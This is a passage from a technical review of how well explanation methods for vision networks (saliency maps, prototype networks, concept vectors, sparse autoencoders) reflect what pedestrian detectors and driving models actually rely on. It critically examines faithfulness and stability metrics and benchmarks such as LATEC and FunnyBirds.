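Suppose two detections lose their response at the same relative rate, so both have an area of 0.4 under *r*. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.4, their scores are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The second map looks twice as faithful only because the detector's initial confidence was lower. In the table, D-Deletion is 2.4 times as high in PIE's high group as in its low group, but the ratio is only 1.1 times as high.

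Dividing each score by the detection's strength fails for weak detections. If the strength is 0.02, a random fluctuation of 0.01 changes the result by half. Florez-Zela therefore sorted the detections into five bins by strength and compared the datasets within each bin. A positive gap means D-Deletion was higher, and so worse, on PIE.

| Detection strength | Detections, PIE / JAAD | D-RISE gap | Eigen-CAM gap |
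|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | −0.003 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | −0.008 |

For D-RISE, the gaps in the three middle bins remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In these bins, a random detection from PIE scored worse than a random one from JAAD in about 70% of pairs. No gap for Eigen-CAM remained significant, but the method may still be unstable across datasets. Its gap of 0.061 is the largest in the table, and its scores vary too much to tell from 300 detections per dataset whether that gap is due to chance.

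D-RISE scored much better than Eigen-CAM overall, averaging 0.112 compared with 0.350. The difference cannot be due to detection strength, because both methods explained the same detections. But D-RISE again benefits from resembling the removal test, since it even uses the same response *f*.

Florez-Zela concludes that D-RISE's faithfulness depends on the dataset. As with the pruned networks, the gaps could also come from the detector, which may be less affected by missing pixels in PIE's images, perhaps because the pedestrians there are larger or less hidden. A random ranking would again be a useful control. Either way, a faithfulness score from one set of roads should not replace a check on another.

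### Explaining a missed person

The audit covers only pedestrians the detector found, although the ones a detector misses matter most for safety. Of the 6,000 sampled, it missed 1,614 in PIE and 1,253 in JAAD, even though Florez-Zela had lowered the confidence threshold to 0.001 to keep weak detections. A real system would miss more. For example, a threshold of 0.25 would discard the third of detected pedestrians in JAAD whose confidence was below 0.164.

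A false alarm is easier to explain than a missed detection because the detector has produced a box that the explanation can target. *Det-LIME* (2026), which adapts LIME to single detections in wildlife images, traces false penguin detections to nearby albatrosses and to the edges of the frame. When a detector misses a person, the target must first come from another source, such as an annotator or a second sensor.

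D-RISE accepts any box as its target, including one the detector never reported. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this with a missed backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such cases the network found useful features and the failure came later, for instance in non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features. An assessor also needs the numbers behind the map, because heat maps usually scale their colors to the range of values present. Straps that raise the similarity from 0.001 to 0.003 can therefore look as important as straps that raise it from 0.1 to 0.9.

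When a detector misses an object, Padmanabhan and colleagues find the output box closest to it and explain that box's class score. In one photograph, the box closest to a missed motorcycle had a confidence of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5, and the explanation map highlighted the tank and the throttle. In another, the top class for the box closest to a missed person was "background", followed by "person".

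These maps show the evidence for the object. Explaining a miss also requires knowing what evidence was missing or counted against the object, and at which stage the detection was lost. If non-maximum suppression deleted the box of a child standing behind an adult, the network may have recognized the child correctly, and no map of its class score will reveal the cause. If a signal post in front of the child lowered the score, the informative pixels are those whose removal raises it. These pixels have negative values, which ODAM and Grad-CAM set to zero.

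D-Deletion cannot grade explanations of misses. A miss has a detection strength close to zero, so the score starts near its best possible value and stays there for almost any saliency map. If an explanation attributes a missed child to a post or a dark coat, a better test would be to digitally remove the post or brighten the coat and check whether the detector then finds the child. Without such a test, the explanation is only a hypothesis. *VISLIX* (2025), which explains detection errors in words, attributes one missed dog to a wooden object in front of its face, poor light and two other possible causes, but does not show which of them mattered.

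Other work only tries to detect misses while the vehicle is driving. *LFA* (2026) trains a second network on the detector's internal responses, with each frame labeled by whether the detector missed at least one object. The second network could trigger a warning, but it does not explain the miss.

### What to explain in a segmentation network

A segmentation network has a score for every class at every pixel. Explaining a single pixel is possible but rarely useful. A common choice is to add up the raw scores for one class over a region *M*:

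*f*(*x*) = Σ_{*p* in *M*} score of the class at pixel *p*

The pixel set *M* can cover one person, all pixels the network labeled "person", or all pixels an annotator labeled "person". If *M* comes from the network's own prediction, the map leaves out any person the network missed. If *M* comes from the annotator's labels, the map includes those people, but it then partly explains "person" labels that the network did not predict.

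*Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision* (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, 2024) compared four methods on street scenes from Zurich. Feature Ablation, the only one new to this report, replaces whole regions and records the change in output. The table gives results for cars, then people. "Highlighted" pixels score at least 80% of the maximum possible.

| Method | Seconds | Change with brightness | Object pixels highlighted | False-positive rate |
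|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 0.043 / 0.022 | 0.472 / 0.287 | 0.026 / 0.096 |
| Feature Ablation | 117 | 0.199 / 0.351 | 0.929 / 0.640 | 0.079 / 0.334 |
| Gradient | 18 | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.001 / 0.003 | 0.125 / 0.167 |
| LIME | 144 | 0.194 / 0.389 | 0.929 / 0.640 | 0.079 / 0.334 |

Mastroianni and Sager-Müller prefer Grad-CAM because it is fast and stable and its heat maps are easy to read, although Feature Ablation and LIME covered the objects better. None of their metrics tests faithfulness. The brightness test compares only the average importance in each map, so a gradient map with mostly tiny values passes almost automatically. Feature Ablation and LIME have identical localization scores, which suggests that both used the same image regions and that these regions largely determined the result.

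The networks themselves were also weak. Over 122 images, the IoU between predicted and annotated people was only about 0.23, compared with 0.63 for cars. An explanation map that misses a person may therefore accurately reflect a network that also missed the person.

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour, in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, presented in December 2025 and published in 2026, do measure the network's response. They tested Grad-CAM and five related methods on aerial images of buildings, keeping only pixels that scored above a threshold of 0.4. Their framework has three tests:

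- Remove the highlighted pixels. A good map should make the segmentation worse.
- Keep only the highlighted pixels. A good map should preserve the segmentation.
- Keep the highlighted pixels together with the building, as marked either by an annotator or by the network. This tests whether the map adds useful surroundings.

Score-CAM, which weights channels by their effect on the output instead of by gradients, clearly outperformed the other methods. Removing the areas it highlighted cut the share of building pixels that the network detected from 94% to 49%, while removing the areas highlighted by the other methods left it at 75% to 89%. When only the highlighted areas remained, the network detected 75% with Score-CAM and 47% to 55% with the others.

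Hammoud and colleagues infer from the third test that surroundings are essential, because segmentation stayed poor even with every annotated building pixel visible. The IoU was 0.34 with Score-CAM and 0.19 to 0.30 with the other methods, down from 0.89 on intact images. But the network also labeled 29% to 52% of the non-building pixels as buildings in this test, and up to 73% when only the highlights remained, compared with 1.4% on intact images. Much of the drop in IoU may therefore come from the network mistaking blanked-out areas for buildings.

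The tests also do not control how much of the image a method highlights. Fake-CAM, the constant map that explains nothing, would keep almost the whole image in the second and third tests and beat every real method. Score-CAM may have won partly because more of its map lies above the threshold. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of highlighted pixels and fill the rest of the image with something the network does not label as a building.

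## Testing the methods and the metrics themselves

Most of the benchmarks so far rank explanation methods by a score. A more basic check is whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) introduced two tests for this, and other researchers have since tested the metrics too.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

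The weight randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues did this one block at a time, from the output back to the input, through all 17 blocks of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A network with random weights has not been trained to recognize birds, so its map for a photograph of a bird should look very different from the trained network's map.

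The label randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorizing the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation method should therefore produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how many blocks had random weights.

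An edge detector would fail both tests because it never uses the network. Guided backpropagation and its variants also produced the maps that most resembled an edge detector's output. An assessor could not use such a map to find a shortcut. The convolutional design is part of the cause. Adebayo and colleagues show for a one-layer network that a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a plain area and changes at an edge, even if the filters are random.

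In the integrated gradients maps, the bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs. With signs included, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were random. The unsigned ranking stayed similar because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference image. Suppose that, with a black reference, three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 and average gradients of 2, 3 and 1. Their scores are 0, 0.3 and 0.9. With random gradients of −1, 2 and −3, the scores are 0, 0.2 and −2.7. Ignoring signs, the ranking is the same, although the two sets of gradients are unrelated.

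### What the randomization tests can miss

A method can pass both tests and still be useless. For example, if a program used a network's weights to generate random numbers and displayed them as a map, any change to the weights would change the map completely. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left the tests out of their benchmark because they give only a pass or fail, not a measure of quality.

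Failing a randomization test is stronger evidence than passing one, but it depends on the images and on how the researcher measures similarity. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) mentions the criticism that task-independent checks may introduce a selection bias. Handwritten digits on a black background illustrate the problem. With a black reference image, integrated gradients has to give the background a score of zero whatever the weights are, so some similarity between the maps from the original and randomized networks is correct. A network that has memorized shuffled labels also has to use the digit to recognize the image.

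### Stability under small changes

Explanation methods can also be too sensitive. Two consecutive frames from a train's camera may look identical to a person, and if the map jumps from a child to the gravel between them, an assessor can't do much with it. The usual measure of this is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map that small amounts of noise can cause:

max-sensitivity = max ‖map(*x* + noise) − map(*x*)‖, for noise no larger than *r*

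The double bars stand for the overall size of the difference. If a map scores two regions 0.6 and 0.8, and slight noise changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, the size of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. Lower values mean a more stable map. In practice, researchers try a limited number of random changes (50 in the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues) and take the largest result.

A stable map may still be wrong. Fake-CAM is perfectly stable because it is constant, but it explains nothing. A more realistic case is Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested it on ViT-B/16, where it had a max-sensitivity of 0.09, the best of 13 methods. But its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point.

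An unstable map may also be faithful. If slight noise makes a network switch from using a person's head to using the legs, a faithful map has to change too. The instability is then a fault in the network that an assessor would want to know about.

### Borrowing from psychological testing

A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers cannot test this directly without knowing the correct saliency map, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested reliability, or consistency, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. Reliability does not guarantee validity, but they argue that a metric must be reliable to be valid.

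They borrowed their measures from psychology, where several raters may give the same person a set of tests. In their analogy, the network is the person, the explanation methods are the tests, and each image is a rater. If a metric is reliable, the images should all rank the methods in roughly the same order. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

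An alpha of 1 means the rankings are the same for every image, and 0 means they are no more alike than random rankings. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They used removal curves and a metric that compares each pixel's score with the effect of removing that pixel alone. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranked the methods across images. The highest alpha was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the explanation methods.

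The order of removal could reverse the ranking. When the most important pixels were replaced first, using the dataset's average color, the gradient multiplied by the image ranked highest. When the least important pixels were replaced first, it ranked last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), scored best. Both methods assign low importance to large plain areas, and replacing a plain area with the average color removes little information.

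A low alpha can also reflect real differences between images. Grad-CAM may be the best method for a photograph of one large object and the worst for a distant pedestrian, and a perfect metric would then rank it differently on the two images. Either way, someone choosing a method cannot tell from an average over thousands of images which one to trust on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

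Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 images from each. Most metrics again correlated weakly with one another. Versions of the same metric that differed only in the replacement value agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. Results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP averages the results of the faster method DeepLIFT over several reference images. On most metrics, it beat DeepLIFT for 60 to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but it usually lost on handwritten digits.

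### How an average hides a disagreement

Researchers usually measure agreement between two metrics by rank correlation. For *n* methods without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Here is a made-up example with three methods, where higher scores are better:

| Method | Faithfulness score | Stability score | Average |
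|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The ranks differ by 2 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (3 × 8) = −1. The two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders. The average puts B first, although neither metric does, and makes A and C look equivalent.

The same thing happens in real benchmarks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, with 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability, and three measure complexity, meaning how concentrated a map is. On images, integrated gradients and LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, had the same average rank (7.5) and median rank (6) across the faithfulness metrics. But LRP Attention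 came first on ROAD and last on the sufficiency metric, while integrated gradients came 12th on ROAD and first on deletion.

Klein and colleagues tested how often the metrics' ranks for a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did so in only 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for stability. The ranks were most often consistent for Kernel SHAP, but mainly because it ranked poorly, with averages of about 14 on both properties. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks next to the average.

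An average rank across metrics can also count one property several times. LATEC's overall recommendation is expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that takes its reference images from the training data. It had the best average rank for stability on images (4.2), ahead of the plain gradient (5.5). Three of the six stability metrics are closely related and rank the methods almost identically. Expected gradients came first on all three but seventh on max-sensitivity. If the three related metrics counted as one, expected gradients would still lead, but by only about 0.6 of a rank, and guided backpropagation, which failed the randomization tests, would move up to second.

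Guided backpropagation also ranked first on two of LATEC's faithfulness metrics. One of them, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels and compares the drop in the output with the total importance of each set. Nishankar and colleagues found that this metric did not distinguish between their methods. The average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for individual images varied by about 0.23 around their average. This may be because each set contained only 224 scattered pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and removing so few rarely affects the output much. Gevaert and colleagues got a much clearer signal from a similar metric on large images by removing whole segments instead.

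### Three large comparisons

Two 2026 benchmarks, one by Nishankar and colleagues and the other by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, focus on whether a ranking obtained with one network holds for another. The second, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compares networks on both photographs and medical images.

| Benchmark | Methods | Networks | Data | Metrics | Best method |
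|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | 17 | Three designs for each of three data types | Nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds | 20 | Expected gradients |
| Nishankar and colleagues | 13 | Eight | 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs | Six, plus computing time | None on all metrics |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | Three | ImageNet and ten medical datasets | Six | A different one for each network |

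Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks if the type of data stays the same, except for those of LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's relatives. Nishankar and colleagues found less consistency. When they ranked methods by the pointing game, the average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box for 98% of images with ResNet-50, but for only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than a random point. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information from the whole image to every cell of the last layer, which may be why Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object.

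The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 0.35 figure comes from a single localization metric that LATEC does not include, and from a wider range of network designs. LATEC ranks the methods on each metric and averages the ranks across metrics, which can smooth out differences. In both benchmarks, Grad-CAM and its relatives also transfer poorly between architectures, as Grad-CAM did on ConvNeXt-Tiny in XAIEV.

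A network's training, as well as its design, affects which explanation method does best. Kowsar and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with two networks that share a transformer design, ViT-Base (trained to classify images) and CLIP (trained to match images with captions). Over all datasets, SmoothGrad did best on ResNet-50 but came second to last on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM did best on ViT-Base, and occlusion did best on CLIP.

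The type of image could change the result just as much. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet photographs but 7.78 on CT scans. On the CT scans, it did worse than a version of integrated gradients with random paths (6.50), which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound.

Some of their details need checking. The text gives Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of integrated gradients the same average rank, 3.33, for ViT-Base on ImageNet, but the table gives 2.17 and 5.17. They also attribute occlusion's perfect stability on ResNet-50 to its fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed on the other two networks, where occlusion was far from perfectly stable.

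Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 test beds with known answers, such as CLEVR-XAI, and found no consensus on which explanation method is best. Some disagreement was inevitable because the test beds did not compare the same methods. Of the 32 methods in the review, 13 appear in only one study. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also found that most of these studies did not analyze earlier test beds, so the conflicting results went largely unnoticed.

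All three benchmarks and the review show that a method's rank depends on the metric and on at least some features of the network and the data. They differ on how far a ranking generalizes and on which method is best.

### Choosing a metric for the question

Metrics for different properties need not agree. An explanation map can be stable but unfaithful, or faithful but too scattered to read. Kowsar and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness and stability as separate properties, and a low correlation between them is not alarming.

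LATEC's faithfulness metrics often disagree, even though they are meant to measure the same property. "Faithfulness" covers several narrower questions. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish metrics that check the most important pixels, the least important pixels, or the whole map. Deleting the most important pixels first suits someone who wants to know what a pedestrian detector relied on. Someone who wants to use a map as evidence that a detector ignores the platform needs to delete the least important pixels first, because the claim is that pixels with low scores don't matter.

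There is therefore little point in looking for the best explanation method in general. An assessor should start from the claim the maps are meant to support, choose metrics that test it, and run them on the network and images in question. If stability is essential, setting a minimum stability score is better than letting a good faithfulness score compensate for poor stability.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to pick metrics that rank methods consistently and do not duplicate each other. In their example with 64 ImageNet photographs, they first discarded metrics with inconsistent rankings (alpha below 0.3). This screening saves computing time, but consistency alone is a risky criterion because a metric that always scores blurry maps higher is also consistent.

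### What a comparison should report

These studies suggest a minimum that a trustworthy comparison should report:

- **Scores for a random map and an edge detector on every metric.** A random point hits 61% of the boxes in the ImageNet-S photographs, so a score of 64% means very little. An edge detector beat most real methods on some tasks in XAI-TRIS. LATEC compares methods only with one another, so its results do not show whether the best of them beats an edge detector.
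- **Results for several networks and several random seeds.** The networks should include different designs and repeated training runs of the same design. Methods that use random noise or masks also need repeated runs. Nishankar and colleagues used eight networks but only one seed, and list this as a limitation.
- **Uncertainty intervals for the differences between methods.** Because every method explains the same images, researchers should compare the scores image by image. They should also report how often one method beats the other, since a few extreme images can dominate an average. Grad-CAM++ had an average max-sensitivity of 18.1 on ViT-B/16 in a test with 100 images, but a median of 2.0, because the worst image scored 523.
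- **Metrics and settings fixed in advance.** Someone who chooses the replacement value after seeing the results can often choose the winner as well. The settings of the explanation methods belong in the plan too. Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment by Nishankar and colleagues, but 0.27 when they repeated the test on fewer images with different code.

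## Prototypes, concepts and internal features

A saliency map shows where in an image a network found something useful, but not what it found there. It therefore cannot distinguish a network that detects faces from one that detects the blur over them. Some properties, such as lighting and weather, have no location, and Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a heat map can hardly display them.

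Three kinds of tool are meant to fill this gap. Prototype networks compare parts of an image with training examples. Concept methods search a layer's activations for a property a person has named. Sparse autoencoders break those activations down into features without anyone specifying them in advance.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the network in the yellow-note experiment. Developers cannot apply it to an existing network and have to train it from the start as a replacement. It needs only a class label for each training image, with no marked parts. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how it classifies an image:

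1. A convolutional network turns the image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with each prototype, a learned list of numbers of the same length, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

According to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose a network has two prototypes for "person", with similarities of 3 and 2, and one for "signal", with a similarity of 1. The score for "person" is 3 + 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and the score for "signal" is 1 − 0.5 × (3 + 2) = −1.5.

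During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training image, so developers can display the prototype as a patch of a real photograph (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). An assessor might learn that a region counted toward "person" because it resembles a particular leg in the training data.

The contribution of each prototype is exact, but the patches and heat maps shown to the assessor are less reliable. Nauta (2023) warns in *PIP-Net* that two patches can be similar to the network without looking similar to a person. In one example, cartoon scenes belong to the same class if they contain a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both, because its training pushes images of the same class toward the same prototypes. Carmichael, Jones and colleagues (2024) find in *Pixel-Grounded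 Prototypical Part Networks* that these networks match prototypes to the entire image, although their heat maps suggest a match with one part of the object.

*Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applied ProtoPNet to obstacles and pedestrians in the OSDaR23 railway recordings. Carefully chosen data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) improved precision, recall and the F1 score. For pedestrians, precision is the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct, recall is the share of pedestrians that get this label, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The study describes the resulting prototypes as "visually robust".

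A prototype that looks right to a person is evidence that the explanation is plausible. To test whether it is also faithful to the model, researchers could cover the matched part of a pedestrian and check whether the class score falls as expected from the weights. ProtoPNet only classifies images, so a train would also need another system to find the pedestrian in the camera frame.

*Quantifying Prototype Stability in ProtoPNet Without Manual Part Annotations* (2026), from the same EU-funded project, AIthena, measures how stable prototypes are by comparing their activation maps under six kinds of image change. Stability differed clearly between two networks and between the kinds of change, but the images showed birds, not railways.

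### Concept vectors

Concept methods can examine an ordinary network after training. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviews more than 30 of them. They are most useful for properties that the network doesn't report itself, such as the body parts of a pedestrian. To find out whether a pedestrian detector represents legs, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect images with and without visible legs.
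2. Run the detector on them and record the activations *a* of one layer.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts from the activations whether legs are present. A linear model answers "yes" if *v* · *a* + *b* > 0.

The list of weights *v* is the concept vector. To test whether the layer contains information about legs, the researcher applies the simple model to new images and measures how often it is right. To test whether legs affect the detector's output *f*, the researcher calculates how fast the output changes as the activations move in the direction of *v*:

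effect = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*

Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 1, the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), and *b* is −1. The linear model gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 2, which indicates legs. If the gradient of the "pedestrian" score is (0.5, −1), the effect is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.2, so a slightly stronger "leg" signal would lower the score. The two tests can give conflicting results because a network may encode information that does not affect its output or affects it in an unexpected way.

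Schwalbe considers concept vectors better suited to assessment than heat maps, because one vector applies to all images, while a heat map applies to a single image. But the vector depends on the example images used to find it. If every example with legs also shows a sidewalk, the vector may represent the sidewalk instead of the legs. The concept's effect on the output is measured as a gradient, so the method can also miss a concept whose influence has leveled off, just as a gradient map misses saturated pixels. Researchers also find only the concepts they think to look for.

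### Sparse autoencoders

One way to find unexpected features is to examine a network's units one at a time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this approach with more than 1,900 participants, who saw example images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but they did far worse when the difference in activation was smaller. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine tested.

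Part of the difficulty is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore looks for features that are spread over many units. It is a small extra network with two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a list of feature values *z*, most of them zero, and the decoder *D* tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimizes

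loss = ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ × Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum, weighted by λ, penalizes many or large feature values. Suppose the activations are 4 and 3. One feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) reconstructs them exactly with a value of 5. Two features that each control one unit also reconstruct them exactly, with values of 4 and 3. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.7 for the pair, so training favors the single feature. Many versions drop the sum and keep only the *k* largest feature values.

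Nobody labels the features during training. Researchers usually name them afterward by looking at the images that activate them most, so each name is an interpretation.

### A planner with one camera

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an end-to-end driving model, which plans a path directly from sensor data. The model receives the front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route intent (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder converts 384 activations into 384 features, with at most 24 active at once.

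Grouping features that were active in the same scenes produced four clusters. One matched left turns, another matched right turns, and the other two matched slow and fast driving straight ahead. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy.

The overall accuracy of 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the route intent is one of the model's inputs. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures average 98.3% only if 78% to 89% of the scenes are straight driving, so always answering "straight" would be right that often.

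For perception, it matters more whether the features depend on the image. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different intents and motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%.

Gagvani and colleagues then used an image generator to turn green traffic lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they increased individual features and measured how much more the model planned to brake. If a feature represents a reason to stop, the change in the feature after the edit and the change in braking should have the same sign. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate, but at that correlation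 one measurement explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Imperfect image edits may account for some of the mismatch.

Finally, they trained a small additional network to correct the predicted errors of the 50 paths. It reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the recorded one by 3.44% with the sparse features as input, 2.74% with the raw activations, and 2.86% with an encoder of the same size that started untrained and learned during the task. The model's original error was 1.40 meters, so the sparse features reduced it by about 5 centimeters, only 1 centimeter more than the raw activations did.

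All these tests were open-loop, meaning they compared plans with recorded drives and the car never acted on a plan. The tests therefore cannot show what would happen if a changed feature led the car into a new situation.

### Switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two larger driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS has separate outputs for properties such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights, so they could measure which features affected which output. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and recorded how the outputs changed.

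Features that responded to a car ahead also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect a spurious correlation, since a car close ahead often means there is an intersection or traffic light. A saliency map of the traffic-light score might highlight the car, but it would not show that the same feature influences the collision score.

They then set three features to zero, chosen because one had a negative influence on several outputs and the other two were closely related to it. The overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score from 0.524, so the original model's score is the fairer baseline. Compliance with the drivable area improved most, from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the model became more cautious.

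The gain doesn't prove that the three features represented a fault. A larger autoencoder, with 1,024 features and 128 active at once, raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. Disturbing the activations can therefore help by itself, so removing three random features would be a useful control.

### Intervention as a common test

A heat map, a patch from a training photograph and a list of active features have different formats, but each implies a prediction about how the network's output will differ if the image or the network is changed. Researchers can test that prediction by making the change and measuring the output.

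| Explanation | Intervention | Prediction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Remove or replace a region | The output falls most for the highest-ranked region |
| Prototype | Alter the matched part of the object | The similarity and the class score fall together |
| Concept vector | Add the concept to the image, or shift the activations along the vector | The output moves in the direction of the calculated effect |
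| Sparse feature | Edit the image, or change the feature directly | Both changes move the output the same way |

Results from one tool can also confirm those from another. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from iPad's input, the sparse features did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the output to that image, so a gradient map of it would have been blank.

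Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a test bed that applies the same intervention to saliency maps and prototypes. It contains rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can render a bird without one of these parts, and the training images include incomplete birds, so a missing part is not unfamiliar to the network. Each explanation is converted into one importance score per part, and the single-deletion score compares these with the actual drops in the class score:

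score = ½ + ½ × average of ρ(importance of each part, drop when that part is missing)

Here ρ is the rank correlation. If an explanation swaps two neighboring ranks among the five parts, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. If the rankings are uncorrelated, the score is 0.5.

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24, which would mean that its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. The benchmark had also drawn each prototype match as a filled box, which sometimes covered almost the whole bird. Using the similarity maps instead raised the score further, to 0.83, but lowered three of the four completeness scores. The network and its prototypes stayed the same, so these differences came entirely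 from the conversion. Hesse and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

The conversion also discards the information that prototypes are supposed to add. A score for the beak measures how much the beak matters, but not whether it matters because it resembles a particular beak in the training data. Testing that would require changing a property of an image region without changing the region's location, for example by blurring a sharp face. An explanation that identifies blur as the cause predicts the effect of this change, while a saliency map does not.

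Interventions inside the network have a problem similar to that of blacked-out pixels, because they can produce activations that no real image would cause. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevented simulated collisions in two selected scenes by changing groups of features related to cars and roads. By their measure, the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Changes that large could alter the planned path regardless of what the features represent.

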